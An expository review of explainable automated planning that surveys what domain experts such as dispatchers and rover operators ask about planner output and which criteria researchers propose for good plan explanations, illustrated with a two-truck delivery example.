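# What domain experts need from explanations of automated planners

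## What does an automated planner do, and why would a domain expert need an explanation?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. An automated planner is software that computes which actions to take, and often when, to reach a goal from a given starting state. The term also covers schedulers, which mainly assign times and resources to tasks. Engineers have applied planners to drilling, electricity networks and the daily activities of Mars rovers.

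In most of this work, a person such as a dispatcher, pilot or rover operator decides whether to accept, change or reject the plan. These people are domain experts who know the work but not necessarily the algorithms. Explainable planning is the study of what information a planner should give people about its plans. In their 2020 survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati wrote that it had become a focus of research in the previous couple of years.

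### A delivery with two trucks

*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that can introduce the basic concepts, simplified here so that only driving takes time. A dispatcher has meat for a butcher and cereals for a grocer. Both packages are at the depot, along with one driver and two trucks, one of them refrigerated. The drive takes 10 minutes between the depot and the grocer, 15 between the grocer and the butcher, and 20 between the depot and the butcher. Meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration.

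The *planning problem* is to find actions that lead from this starting state to the *goal*, which is to have meat at the butcher's and cereals at the grocer's. Every action has *preconditions*, facts that must hold before it can happen, and *effects*, the facts it changes. In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025), which uses a variant of the same example, an item can be loaded only if it is in the same place as the truck, and afterwards it is in the truck and no longer at that place. A *constraint* is a restriction that every solution must respect, such as the 21-minute limit. The *cost* is the number the planner uses to rank solutions. In the example it is the time until the last delivery; in other work it might be energy or risk.

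Krarup and colleagues write all this as ⟨I, G, A, M⟩: an initial state, a goal, a set of actions and a metric, the function that computes the cost. Constraints are expressed as conditions and durations of actions, and as timed events such as spoilage, which happen at a fixed time whatever the driver does. This whole formal description is the *planning model*. A *plan* is a collection of actions, each with a start time and a duration, that turns the initial state into one where the goal holds.

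| Minute | Refrigerated truck | Unrefrigerated truck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | leaves for the grocer with both packages | leaves for the butcher with both packages |
| 10 | delivers cereals, leaves for the butcher | on the road |
| 20 | on the road | delivers meat, leaves for the grocer |
| 25 | delivers meat, finished | on the road |
| 35 | | delivers cereals, finished |

If the unrefrigerated truck went to the grocer first, the meat would reach the butcher at minute 25, four minutes too late. The truck therefore has to take the longer route, and the job takes 35 minutes instead of 25. Both plans in the table are valid because they reach the goal without breaking any constraint, but only the 25-minute plan is optimal.

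Anyone can check that by hand on a problem this small, but on a large one the planner may not find the best plan. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, point out that limits on time and memory commonly leave a planner with a valid plan rather than the best one, and that a planner may fail to find any plan even when one exists.

### How a plan differs from a classification

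Explainable AI first developed around machine learning, which was the main subject of the programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched in 2016. A typical product of machine learning is a classifier, which takes an input such as a medical scan and returns a label such as "cancer". Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, argued that planning starts from a better position because a planner works from an explicit model. They cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott's maxim that such a model should contain "axioms, not advice". The model describes what can happen at the depot and on the road, but not how to search for a plan. A dispatcher can therefore check the entry "meat spoils after 21 minutes" without understanding the search, whereas a single weight in a neural network can't be read this way.

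Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage has limits. Mathematicians thoroughly understand linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, but its results are still hard to justify without an appeal to authority. Planners have the same problem. Many of them choose actions by estimating the remaining distance to the goal, and that estimate means nothing to a dispatcher. She can, however, follow what the model contains and how it affects the plan.

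Those consequences can be hard to trace because the choices in a plan depend on one another, whereas a classifier can label each scan separately. In the delivery example, going to the grocer first is right for one truck and ruins the meat in the other. Fox and colleagues give a harder case from the control of an electricity network, where a planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The action looks pointless on its own, but it allowed the network to meet peak demand that evening without overheating. By then the load would have been too heavy to reconfigure the network, so the planner had to act earlier. An engineer would need to know about the evening peak to understand the afternoon's action.

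The expert can also propose an alternative. Fox and colleagues suspect that someone who asks "why did you do that?" often means "I would have done B". With a planner, someone can add B to the problem and compute what follows from it. Contrastive explanation relies on this to answer "why this rather than that?" by comparing the plan with an alternative. A doctor who disputes a classifier's label can name another diagnosis but can't work through it in the same way, because the network contains no explicit account of the disease. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) adds a practical reason to consider the expert's proposal. Where times and quantities matter, a planner cannot be expected to produce optimal plans, so the proposal may be better.

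### Who receives the explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues sort the recipients of explanations by role. The *end user* works with the planner or is affected by its plans. The *domain designer* builds the planning model. The *algorithm designer* develops the planning software and often shares no expertise with the domain designer. These groups need different explanations. A picture of the search tree can help an algorithm designer find a fault. A formal certificate that a problem has no solution can help a domain designer repair a model, but it may be far too complicated for an end user, who usually wants to know which parts of the problem led to this plan.

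"Domain expert" is not one of these roles. Chakraborti and colleagues class people who use a planner for decision support as end users, so a dispatcher who consults a planner before sending out a truck is an end user. So is a robot's human teammate, who may have no special knowledge of the task. Experts sometimes also do part of the domain designer's job by checking the model. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues describe a project to automate drilling in which users at first asked mostly about the model, to make sure that it was correct. They asked more about particular actions only once they had come to trust it.

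Studies often recruit people who don't do the work being planned. For the study that contains the delivery example, Krarup and colleagues recruited 20 participants through Prolific, an online service that supplies volunteers for research. Their occupations included software engineer, carer and therapist. Such participants can show how an attentive outsider reasons about two trucks and a time limit. The study gave them all the information needed to write the model. That was sensible for its purpose, but it meant that no participant could object, as a working driver might, that the description had left out something about the road.

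### Planning before the goals are settled

In *Planning as an Iterative Process* (2012), David Smith, a planning researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, argued that real planning, unlike the delivery example, often begins without a finished goal. He drew on the two Mars Exploration Rovers. During their first year of operation, a large group met every Martian night to decide what a rover should do the next day. The group included geologists, atmospheric scientists and biologists, as well as engineers who knew the instruments, the power supply or the driving. They wanted more than the rover's time, energy and data storage allowed. Their requests also conflicted, since a camera needs good light while an infrared spectrometer needs to be cold and in the dark.

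Planning software came in late, when a specialist placed the chosen activities on timelines in a system called MAPGEN, which filled in details and flagged violated constraints. Smith calls this approach quite successful, but objects that it treats planning as a separate step that starts after the scientists have fully specified what they want. He says the scientists begin without a clear idea of what is achievable, how much one goal is worth relative to another, or what they prefer. They find out by proposing options and looking at what each would involve.

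Smith therefore wanted to bring in the planner much earlier. The scientists would look at a plan, keep some activities, drop others and add conditions, such as doing one measurement before 4pm, and the planner would compute a new plan within those limits. In the first rounds it should return several different kinds of plan, since nobody can yet say which is best. He thought that asking the scientists for their preferences would annoy them, take too long and miss the preferences they do not know they have. A concrete plan helps reveal these because people can see what they dislike in it.

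Smith's paper sets out a research challenge and reports no trial of such a planner, so it is evidence about how rover scientists worked but doesn't show whether earlier planning would have improved their choices. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues build directly on its view of explanation. In their process, the user questions a plan, sees an alternative and questions again, until the user finds a plan satisfactory or decides that their own solution is better. An explanation in such a process can do more than justify the planner's first proposal, since it may also give the expert a reason to change the problem.

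### Why a specialist objects

Suppose the dispatcher asks why the 25-minute plan does not use the unrefrigerated truck. She may have made a mistake in her reasoning, perhaps by assuming that either truck could visit the grocer first and overlooking that the meat would then spend 25 minutes without refrigeration. People cannot search through combinations as a planner can, and Chakraborti and colleagues treat this gap as one of the two basic reasons for explaining a plan. The other is a difference between the planner's model and the person's. Here, pointing out the spoilage limit is enough for her to withdraw the objection, and the plan does not change.

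She may instead have a preference that nobody stated. The goal in the example covers only the two packages, so the plan leaves the truck wherever it makes its last delivery. Suppose the dispatcher also wants the truck back at the depot. The refrigerated truck then has to drive another 20 minutes from the butcher's and the unrefrigerated one only 10 from the grocer's, so both return at minute 45 and the ten-minute advantage disappears. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024) remark in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences* that plans often disappoint because people and planners evaluate them differently. Borgo and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user would like one truck to make both deliveries so that the other stays in reserve, and the job then takes 104 units of time instead of 62. The explanation can only show how much time the preference adds, and the user has to decide whether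 a truck in reserve is worth the extra 42 units. If she decides it is, the goal or the cost measure has to change.

The model may also lack a fact. In the original version of the delivery example, the bridge between the depot and the butcher has a weight limit, which the simpler version leaves out. Suppose the only truck available is heavy and unrefrigerated. A planner using the simpler model would return the 35-minute plan, which crosses the bridge. With the weight limit in the model, there is no plan, because the only other road passes the grocer and the meat spoils on the way. Such omissions are not unusual. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) observe in *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* that planning models are often approximate. Complex goals and constraints are also hard to represent accurately. A driver who knows about the weight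 limit should reject the plan, and someone should then correct the model.

Even with a good model, the planner can also miss the best plan if its search stops too early. An expert who spots a shorter route has then found a better plan by the planner's own criteria.

All these objections can begin with the same words. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues conclude that one cannot truly know why a user asks a question about a plan, and they also do not assume that the planner's model is correct. The second point matters most when the model is missing a fact, because an explanation computed from the model will be missing it too. For the heavy truck, the explanation would correctly give the spoilage limit as the reason for going to the butcher first, but it would leave out the fact that the truck is too heavy for the bridge.

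### Trust, reliance and override

Many papers in the field give trust as a reason for explaining plans. *Trust* is a person's attitude towards the planner, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is the person's behaviour, meaning whether they accept the planner's proposals or *override* (reject or change) them. A person's reliance does not always match their trust. A dispatcher may trust the planner and still send the truck by her own route, or doubt it and accept the plan because the driver is waiting.

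Borgo and colleagues expect that letting users explore alternatives will increase their confidence in the planner and give them evidence for accepting or rejecting plans. These benefits can conflict. More confidence helps when the plan is good and the user's objection is mistaken. In the heavy truck example, it does harm because the driver's doubt is the only safeguard left. Experts need calibrated trust, which leads them to accept good plans and reject bad ones. A higher score on a trust questionnaire is not enough to show that an explanation has produced this kind of trust.

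## What do people ask about a plan?

In *Explainable Planning*, Fox and colleagues listed six questions that a planner should be able to answer. They are planning researchers, and they don't report basing the list on interviews or a survey. The table applies each question to the delivery example.

| Question | In the delivery example | Kind of answer proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | Why does the refrigerated truck go to the grocer first? | Name the later action that this one makes possible, unless that is obvious. |
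| Why didn't you do something else? | Why doesn't it go to the butcher first? | Show that the alternative fails or is no better. Here the job would take 35 minutes instead of 25. |
| Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine? | Why is the refrigerated truck cheaper than the other one? | Compare the plans on the measure in question, or point out that the planner used another. Here it minimised time, not money. |
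| Why can't you do that? | Why is there no plan for the heavy truck? | Show what puts the goal out of reach. The truck is too heavy for the bridge, and the meat spoils on the other road. |
| Why do I need to replan now? | Why change the plan when the truck has only just left? | Name the fact that the plan relied on and that has changed, such as a road closure between the grocer and the butcher. |
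| Why don't I need to replan? | The truck is five minutes late, so why keep the plan? | Show that the remaining actions still work. The meat is refrigerated and will not spoil. |

Fox and colleagues warn against answers that state the obvious. "Because it got me closer to the goal" is useless, since the person asking wants information she thinks the planner has and she lacks. In a long plan, she may not see which later action depends on an earlier one, so naming the later action helps. In the delivery example, she can see that the truck visits the grocer to deliver cereals, so if she asks the first question, she probably means the second.

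An answer can also lead to another question. In an example with two rovers, Fox and colleagues imagine someone asking why Rover 0 collected a rock sample. If Rover 1 collects it instead, the plan takes 63 units of time rather than 53. But Rover 1 then does everything, so the person asks why. If the planner is forced to use Rover 0, it produces a plan in which that rover drives to the site and does nothing useful there. The alternative plans don't show the actual reason, which is that the rock sample is the only job Rover 0 can do. It cannot reach the soil site, and only Rover 1 has the right camera for the photograph.

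"Why can't you do that?" is often harder to answer than in the heavy truck example, because most problems have far more possibilities than two roads. Planners are usually poor at proving that no plan exists. Even when there is a proof, Fox and colleagues consider it extremely challenging to turn an exhaustive search into a short argument.

The two questions about replanning come up while someone is carrying out the plan. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that detected, during an inspection, that two points on its later route were not connected. Its software kept a list of the facts the plan relied on, so it could identify the missing connection and the action that had become impossible, which was due about 186 time units later. More often, an action takes longer than expected. The refrigerated truck can be five minutes late without harm, but the unrefrigerated one reaches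 the butcher with one minute to spare, so a two-minute delay ruins its plan.

### Questions from people watching a plan

To find out what people ask in practice, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues recruited 15 people through Prolific, aged 21 to 39, who had no professional connection with planning. Each received a detailed description of three problems and watched a short animation of a plan for each. In the first, a family crossed a river under restrictions on who could sail the boat. In the second, trucks and aeroplanes delivered six packages, and in the third, a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants replayed each animation and wrote down questions until they could think of no more. They could ask anything about the first plan, but only about decisions or actions in the other two.

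The participants asked 168 questions: 157 why-questions, six what-questions and five how-questions. Why-questions also made up 65 of the 67 questions about the first animation, so the restriction on the later animations does not explain why they were so common. The researchers then sorted the questions by what the participant seemed to be comparing.

| What the question was about | Number |
|---|---|
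| Why the plan includes an action | 75 |
| Why the plan uses one action rather than another | 35 |
| Why the plan leaves out an action | 17 |
| Why an action happens at a particular time | 14 |
| Why actions happen in a particular order | 10 |
| Anything else, including "what" and "how" questions | 17 |

Krarup and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the questions were contrastive. That figure depends on the assumption, which Fox and colleagues largely share, that a why-question usually implies an alternative even if the person never names one. Participants named a different action they had expected in only 35 questions, about a fifth. One participant, for example, asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman and added that the fisherman should pick up the daughter. In the largest group, with 75 questions, the only alternative was that the action should not happen. Such a question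 shows that an action surprised someone, but gives a planner much less to compare it with.

The set-up also limited what people could ask. The participants already knew the rules, so they had little reason to ask about the model. Every animation showed a working plan, so nobody could ask why no plan existed. Because the participants had no decision to make about the plan, their questions reflect what puzzled them rather than what they needed to know to accept or reject it.

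Questions about timing were rare here, but that probably depends on the task, since people have more reason to question times when choosing them is the planner's main job. In *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (2024), participants looked at schedules for household appliances, and some wanted to know why the washing machine ran at one time rather than another. When they put such questions to the study's system, it tended to add unwanted tasks to the schedule. Some participants asked for more types of question.

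### Questions from experts in algorithms

Two studies asked people who develop or study planning software what they ask about a plan. These people were experts in algorithms, not in the work being planned, so we can't assume that a dispatcher or a rover operator would give the same answers.

In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021) looked at motion planning, which computes how a robot should move its body and joints. They analysed online questionnaire answers from 29 people with at least a year's experience, of whom 26 were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or faculty members and one worked in industry. The questionnaire combined open questions with pictures of a simulated robot reaching for a shelf or a washing machine.

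The researchers identified five things that need explaining:

- why the planner failed
- why it chose an unexpected movement
- why it took so long
- why the cost was not lower
- why two constraints conflict

Of these items, the questionnaire itself had raised failure and unexpected movement, and the participants added computing time and cost. The researchers inferred the last item from criticism of their sample explanations. One sample attributed a failure to limits on speed, target position and collisions that the robot could not all meet at once. Three participants said it should also explain why these limits conflicted.

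The wording of the questionnaire affected the answers too. When the researchers asked for typical reasons why planners fail or behave unexpectedly, the experts mostly pointed to the algorithm, such as a badly chosen setting. When they asked what explanations would be useful, many experts talked about the planning problem instead, such as an object out of reach or a cluttered room. Seven of the 29 wanted hints about what to change, such as moving an object two centimetres closer so that the robot could grasp it.

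Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, studied software that finds collision-free routes for many robots at once. They interviewed four experts for about an hour each: three research scientists or research leads from industry and a professor with strong industry links. Between them, they had worked on warehouses, mining, construction, transport and computer games. Ten more experts then completed a questionnaire and commented on a first version of the list.

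The resulting list has 23 why-questions, including a few added from earlier papers. Many would make sense to the dispatcher, such as why a robot took one route when the user expected another. Others concern traffic between robots, including congestion and deadlock. Only someone who has seen many plans would ask some of the questions, such as why one robot always gets priority. Four of the ten questionnaire participants wanted to know why the algorithm took so long on a particular problem or map.

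The list contains only why-questions because Brandao and colleagues rewrote the others. One expert asked, "how should I change the layout in order to reduce congestion?" The researchers define an explanation as an answer to a why-question, so they recorded this as a question about the cause of congestion, with a change to the map as a possible answer. The rewritten questions keep the original subjects but don't show how often the experts were asking how to fix a problem.

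The interviewees also thought that warehouse engineers would want explanations of robots' behaviour as it happened, and that game designers would ask why a character waited or found no route. These are informed guesses, because the study included no on-site engineers or game designers. Brandao and colleagues recommend studying both groups. One interviewee thought that people who work beside robots need the robots to move predictably more urgently than they need explanations.

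### Questions from people who make plans at work

There is less evidence from working planners, but their questions have a different emphasis. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) lists six types of question from future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. Suppose the dispatcher wants both deliveries made and the truck back at the depot by minute 40. The full round takes 45 minutes, so she can achieve any two of these goals but not all three.

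| Situation | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| She insists on all three goals, and there is no plan | Why is the task unsolvable? | The three goals conflict. |
| | How can I make it solvable? | Give up one of the three. |
| She has a plan for both deliveries | Why isn't the truck back by minute 40? | That conflicts with making both deliveries. |
| | What if I insist on it? | You will lose one of the deliveries. |
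| | Can it be back by then? | No. |
| | How can it be back by then? | Give up one of the deliveries. |

Fouilhé and colleagues answer "why not", "what if" and "can" questions from the same information about conflicts, changing only the wording of the answer. But "can" questions have an unstated condition. When the company's planners gave sample answers, they never considered dropping a goal that the current plan already met. A dispatcher who asks "can the truck be back by minute 40?" would therefore mean "without losing a delivery".

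The paper gives almost no other information about how the researchers collected these questions. It mentions "an interview" with the end users but doesn't report how many people took part, what jobs they did or what the interviewer asked. It also doesn't explain how the researchers derived six types of question from what the planners said. The list is good evidence that these questions came up at one company, but it can't show how common they were or what else the planners asked.

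A logistics project at Airbus supports the same conclusion. *An Operator-Centric Trustable Decision-Making Tool for Planning Ground Logistic Operations* (Eifler, Beriachvili and colleagues, 2025) describes work with engineers in Hamburg who plan the storage of aircraft parts arriving on Beluga cargo planes. The parts wait on racks that staff can reach only from the ends. If they are stored in the wrong order, moving one out of the way takes 30 minutes. Experienced engineers plan the storage by hand, and a change in flights or production can require up to two hours of replanning.

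These engineers want to explore trade-offs, such as whether they can keep a rack empty and still make fewer than two swaps. When no plan exists, they want to know which limit to loosen, or whether to delay a part or some maintenance. Eifler and colleagues tested their software with working planning engineers in May 2025, but don't report the number of participants or a count of their questions. The Airbus work and the manufacturing interviews belong to the same European research project, TUPLES, and the two papers share authors, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent studies would provide.

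*PlanningVis* (2019) provides some older evidence that people ask "what if" questions. Six experts from a company involved in production planning described what-if analysis as common and crucial to their daily work. The interviewers had just shown them a system built for such analysis, so the experts were confirming an idea rather than raising it themselves.

In *User perspectives on AI explainability in aerospace manufacturing*, Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues (2025) asked 15 aerospace professionals to sort 15 features of a planning and scheduling tool by whether each made the tool easier to understand. The professionals gave the highest priority to transparency of the algorithms and consistently saw technical jargon as a hindrance. These results don't necessarily conflict with the animation study, in which people rarely asked how the planner worked, because the professionals were judging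 features the researchers had chosen and had no particular plan to question. People who want a transparent algorithm may still ask about details of the plan, such as the truck, when they are shown one.

### How the lists compare

| Question | Researchers' list | Lay participants watching plans | Algorithm experts | Working planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why this and not that? | yes | 127 of 168 | yes | yes, about unmet goals |
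| Why at this time or in this order? | no | 24 of 168 | yes | no |
| Why is there no plan? | yes | could not arise | yes | yes |
| What should I change? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Can I add this, or what if I do? | no | no | no | yes |
| Why did the planner take so long? | no | no | yes | no |
| Why should I replan, or not? | yes | no | no | no |

Some form of "why this and not that?" appears in every column, and "Why is there no plan?" appears wherever the method allowed it. Both algorithm experts and working planners ask for a remedy, but the experts may want to change a software setting, while the planners want to know which goal or limit to give up.

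Only the working planners asked "Can I?" and "what if?", probably because they were still deciding what the plan should achieve, like the rover scientists Smith described, while the lay participants were watching a finished plan. Nobody asked about replanning, probably because none of these studies followed people who were carrying out a plan. The absence of such questions is therefore not evidence that people carrying out a plan don't need them answered.

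Even a count of questions from real use can mislead, because people ask what the software makes easy to ask. In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, lay users often struggled to formulate questions and asked only a narrow range. The researchers therefore added suggested questions to the chat version of their system, which 66 lay participants used in the main study. About 62% of the questions these participants asked came from the suggestions. They asked "can" questions far more than any other type. Fouilhé and colleagues think this may be because the software often suggested asking whether the plan could meet any more goals.

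People have to suspect a problem before they can ask about it. A dispatcher who doesn't know about a bridge's weight limit has no reason to ask whether the planner's model includes it.

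## What criteria have been proposed for a good explanation of a plan?

When the dispatcher asks "why not the unrefrigerated truck?", the software could show her a number, a reason or the whole planning model, and all of these could be correct. Researchers have proposed criteria for choosing between such answers, some drawn from studies of how people explain things to each other and others from logic. Most of the criteria are based on arguments about what should help, so they still need testing with people who do the work.

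### Criteria from social science

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) objected that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. He surveyed more than 250 social science publications and identified findings he thought the field had overlooked.

One is that explanations are *contrastive*. Miller calls the alternative the person has in mind the *foil*. The dispatcher's foil is the unrefrigerated truck, so an answer that only shows how well the refrigerated truck works wouldn't answer her question. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that draws on the survey, adds the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that a foil makes the explainer's job easier, because the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases, not every cause of what happened. For example, both trucks drive equally fast, so the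 answer can leave out their speed.

Explanations are also *selected*. People rarely expect an explanation to include every cause of an event. They pick one or two from what may be an infinite number, and Miller notes that cognitive biases influence the choice. This could matter to an expert, because the cause the explainer leaves out may be the one she would have disputed.

Finally, explanations are *social*. People use them to pass on knowledge in a conversation or other interaction, and fit them to what they think the other person believes. For example, "The meat would spoil" may help a new dispatcher but add nothing to what an experienced one knows.

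Miller also found that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Suppose a planner works with uncertain driving times and reports that a route fails in three cases out of ten. The dispatcher will want to know the cause, such as a level crossing that is often closed. She still needs the odds to decide whether to take the risk, and Miller accepts that likelihood matters.

Planning researchers have adopted these findings, sometimes in a narrow form. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) turns them into requirements for an algorithm that compares two plans. The algorithm should build a contrastive account, include only the differences between the plans, and reduce communication time. The last requirement is the paper's version of "social", but a quick explanation can still fail to account for what the listener believes.

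Miller focuses on "everyday" explanations of why a particular thing happened, which include explanations of a single plan. But his complaint about researchers' intuition concerned explanations for lay users, and a specialist may well want more than one or two causes.

### Something the expert did not know

Fox and colleagues warn against answers such as "because it got me closer to the goal", which implies that an explanation should give the person information they don't already have. They also rule out retelling the algorithm's steps in plain English.

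In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup and colleagues also exclude explanations that only repeat the user's own demand. If the dispatcher insists on the unrefrigerated truck and the plan gets worse, telling her that it got worse because she insisted doesn't help. The explanation has to come from some other part of the problem, such as the spoilage limit.

### Certainty through proof

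In *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012) wanted to rule out answers that are new to the expert but wrong. They had in mind people who carry out plans in settings such as firefighting and evacuation. These people are competent themselves and may scrutinise what a system recommends. If they can't see the reasons, they may disregard the system, particularly in a critical situation.

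Seegebarth and colleagues therefore construct each explanation as a formal proof, using the plan and a record of how the planner built it. Their rules count a step as necessary in any of these cases:

- it achieves one of the goals
- it makes another necessary step possible
- it is part of a larger task that the problem specifies or that is itself necessary

Seegebarth and colleagues give the example of a plan for sending a photograph from a phone. Opening the album is necessary because the user can select a picture only there. Selecting the picture is necessary because the phone can't send it otherwise, and the user asked to send it. If the planner is sound, meaning that every plan it returns solves the problem, these proofs of necessity are always valid. They conclude that the user can "always feel certain" about the explanations, and that this helps to establish trust.

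The guarantee is limited, because "necessary" only means that a step contributes to the plan at hand. In the delivery example, driving to the butcher's is necessary because the meat has to be there, and the same proof works for the 35-minute plan. The proof rules out invented reasons, but it can't show the dispatcher why one truck is better than the other.

It also assumes that the planning model is correct. If the model lacks the bridge's weight limit, the proof for the heavy truck is flawless, but the truck still can't cross. *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2021) proposes a version with dialogue that has the same weakness. It presents the plan as an argument that the user can attack with *critical questions* about its premises. The argument stands if the planning model supports none of the objections. A driver's objection that the truck is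 too heavy would fail because the model contains nothing about weight.

### Four requirements from model reconciliation

Model reconciliation means explaining a plan by telling the person where the planner's model differs from hers. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues proposed it in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) as an alternative to what they call a soliloquy, in which the system explains its plan purely in terms of its own model. They set out four requirements. In the table, π* is the planner's plan and M is the person's model after she has heard the explanation. C(π*, M) is the cost of the plan in that model, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in it.

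| Requirement | Meaning | Formal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | After the explanation, no other plan looks better to her. | C(π*, M) = C*(M) |
| Conciseness | The explanation is short enough to take in easily. | As few corrections to her model as possible |
| Monotonicity | Later information about the planner's model does not undo the explanation. | The equation for completeness still holds after any further corrections |
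| Computability | The planner can compute the explanation easily. | None given |

Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that has to carry a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso, so the plan is to pick up the block, tuck in the arm, move and put the block down. The person operating the robot knows none of this and thinks tucking in the arm is a wasted step.

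If she learns that the robot can move only with its arm tucked in, the plan becomes the best one in her model. This explanation is complete and as short as possible. But if she later reads that the torso must also be down, the plan will look as though it will fail, because she still doesn't know that tucking in the arm lowers the torso. The explanation was complete but not monotonic. To be monotonic, it also had to include that fact. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines a monotonic explanation as one after which nothing more she could learn about the robot's model would make the plan invalid or less than optimal. News from outside the model, such as a blocked corridor, can and should still overturn the plan.

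These definitions rest on strong assumptions. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the planner has access to the person's model, although they say that in practice the planner would have to learn it. They also assume that the person can find the best plan as well as the planner can. Someone who can't do this may know every relevant fact and still not see why the plan is good.

### What a person who may override needs

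The four requirements mainly help bring the person's model closer to the planner's. A person who can override the plan also has to judge whether to agree with the planner's model. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) suggests starting from what she will do with the explanation. A domain expert may want to understand how the system works, learn how it arrives at unexpected results, or compare its behaviour with her own expectations. If she also wants to act on the result, she needs guidance. Čyras and colleagues call explanations *actionable* if they tell her how to get a better outcome, and found that existing methods did not often provide such explanations.

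Four further criteria follow from this, but they don't all have the same backing.

| Criterion | Basis | In the delivery example |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of the alternative | Published: Fox and colleagues | 35 minutes instead of 25 |
| What could be relaxed | Published: Čyras and colleagues, among others | A cool box that keeps the meat fresh for 25 minutes |
| An answer in time to act | Partly published: Seegebarth and colleagues stress speed, but the link to a deadline is inferred from practice | Before the driver has to leave |
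| The limits of the model | Inferred from practice | The plan takes no account of weight limits on roads |

Fox and colleagues suggest comparing the total costs of the two courses of action. They point out that this comparison can go wrong if the planner undoes the user's choice and returns to its original plan. For example, the truck might set off for the butcher's and turn straight back, so the extra cost would measure only the detour.

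Čyras and colleagues illustrate relaxation with a telecommunications network. If no route satisfies all the limits, the system should name the limits that conflict and suggest loosening one, such as the number of links a signal may cross. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues describe similar suggestions called *excuses*, which are changes to the starting facts that would make an unsolvable problem solvable. Designers can give each change a penalty so that the planner selects more realistic ones, such as a cool box rather than a butcher's shop closer to the depot.

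*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* distinguishes between changes to the problem that allow what the user wants in some plans and changes that ensure it in all of them. The cool box allows the unrefrigerated truck to visit the grocer first but doesn't force it to. If the dispatcher needs the truck back at the depot every evening, she wants a change that ensures it.

Seegebarth and colleagues built a prototype that produced its proofs within a few seconds, not counting any time needed to translate them into words or pictures. Fox and colleagues observe that people usually discover a failing plan too late to replan efficiently. A designer cannot infer from either point how long a particular dispatcher can wait for an explanation, because that depends on her work.

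Disclosing the model's limits is a proposed criterion because of situations such as the heavy truck on the bridge, and because, according to Krarup and colleagues, planning models are often approximate. The criterion is hard to meet because a planner can't list the facts its model lacks. But it can show what it took into account, and an expert may then notice a gap.

### Three answers to one question

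Suppose the dispatcher knows the driving times but thinks that meat keeps for an hour without refrigeration. In her model, both trucks finish in 25 minutes. She needs no explanation under the formal definition of completeness, because the planner's plan is already as good as any other in her model. Her question is still sensible, so the table uses a stricter test, under which an answer is complete if it lets her work out that no plan with the unrefrigerated truck is as good.

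| Criterion | "It takes 10 minutes longer" | "The meat would spoil, so that truck must visit the butcher first" | A full list of the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | yes | yes | no |
| Selected and concise | yes | yes | no |
| Tells her something new | yes | yes | yes, among much that she knows |
| Follows from the model | yes | yes | yes |
| Complete | no | yes | yes, if she can work out the consequences |
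| Monotonic | no | yes | yes |
| Cost of the alternative | yes | no, but she can work it out | no, but she can work it out |
| What could be relaxed | no | hinted at | every candidate, with no guidance |
| Limits of the model | no | no | an expert may notice a gap |

The first answer is true and useful, but she has to take it on trust. She still gets 25 minutes when she does the sums herself, and she can't tell whether she or the planner has made a mistake. Krarup and colleagues would call this answer descriptive rather than causal, and participants in an earlier study of theirs also wanted deeper explanations than a side-by-side comparison of plans.

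The second answer corrects her actual mistake. She can add up the 20 minutes to the butcher's and the 15 to the grocer's and get 35. The answer would work less well for someone who didn't know the roads, since it doesn't mention that visiting the butcher first takes longer. It also doesn't give the 21-minute limit, which she needs to judge whether a cool box would solve the problem.

The full list does badly on most criteria, but it is the only one of the three answers that could help a driver who knows about the bridge. If she finds driving times, refrigeration and spoilage on it but nothing about weight, she has a reason to doubt the plan. The second answer gives her no such reason, although it best explains the planner's choice.

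A better reply would combine parts of all three: "The meat keeps for only 21 minutes without refrigeration, so the unrefrigerated truck would have to visit the butcher first and would take 35 minutes instead of 25. If the meat kept for 25 minutes, either truck would do. The plan accounts for driving times and spoilage but not road restrictions." This reply is still short because the example is small.

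### Where the criteria conflict

Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) say their requirements often conflict, and show this with two simple kinds of explanation. A *plan patch* lists only the differences between the two models that concern actions in the plan. It is short and easy to compute, but it can leave out differences that matter. For example, the planner's plan uses the refrigerated truck, so a plan patch could omit how quickly meat spoils in the other truck. A *model patch* lists every difference. It is complete, monotonic and just as easy to compute, but it can be very long.

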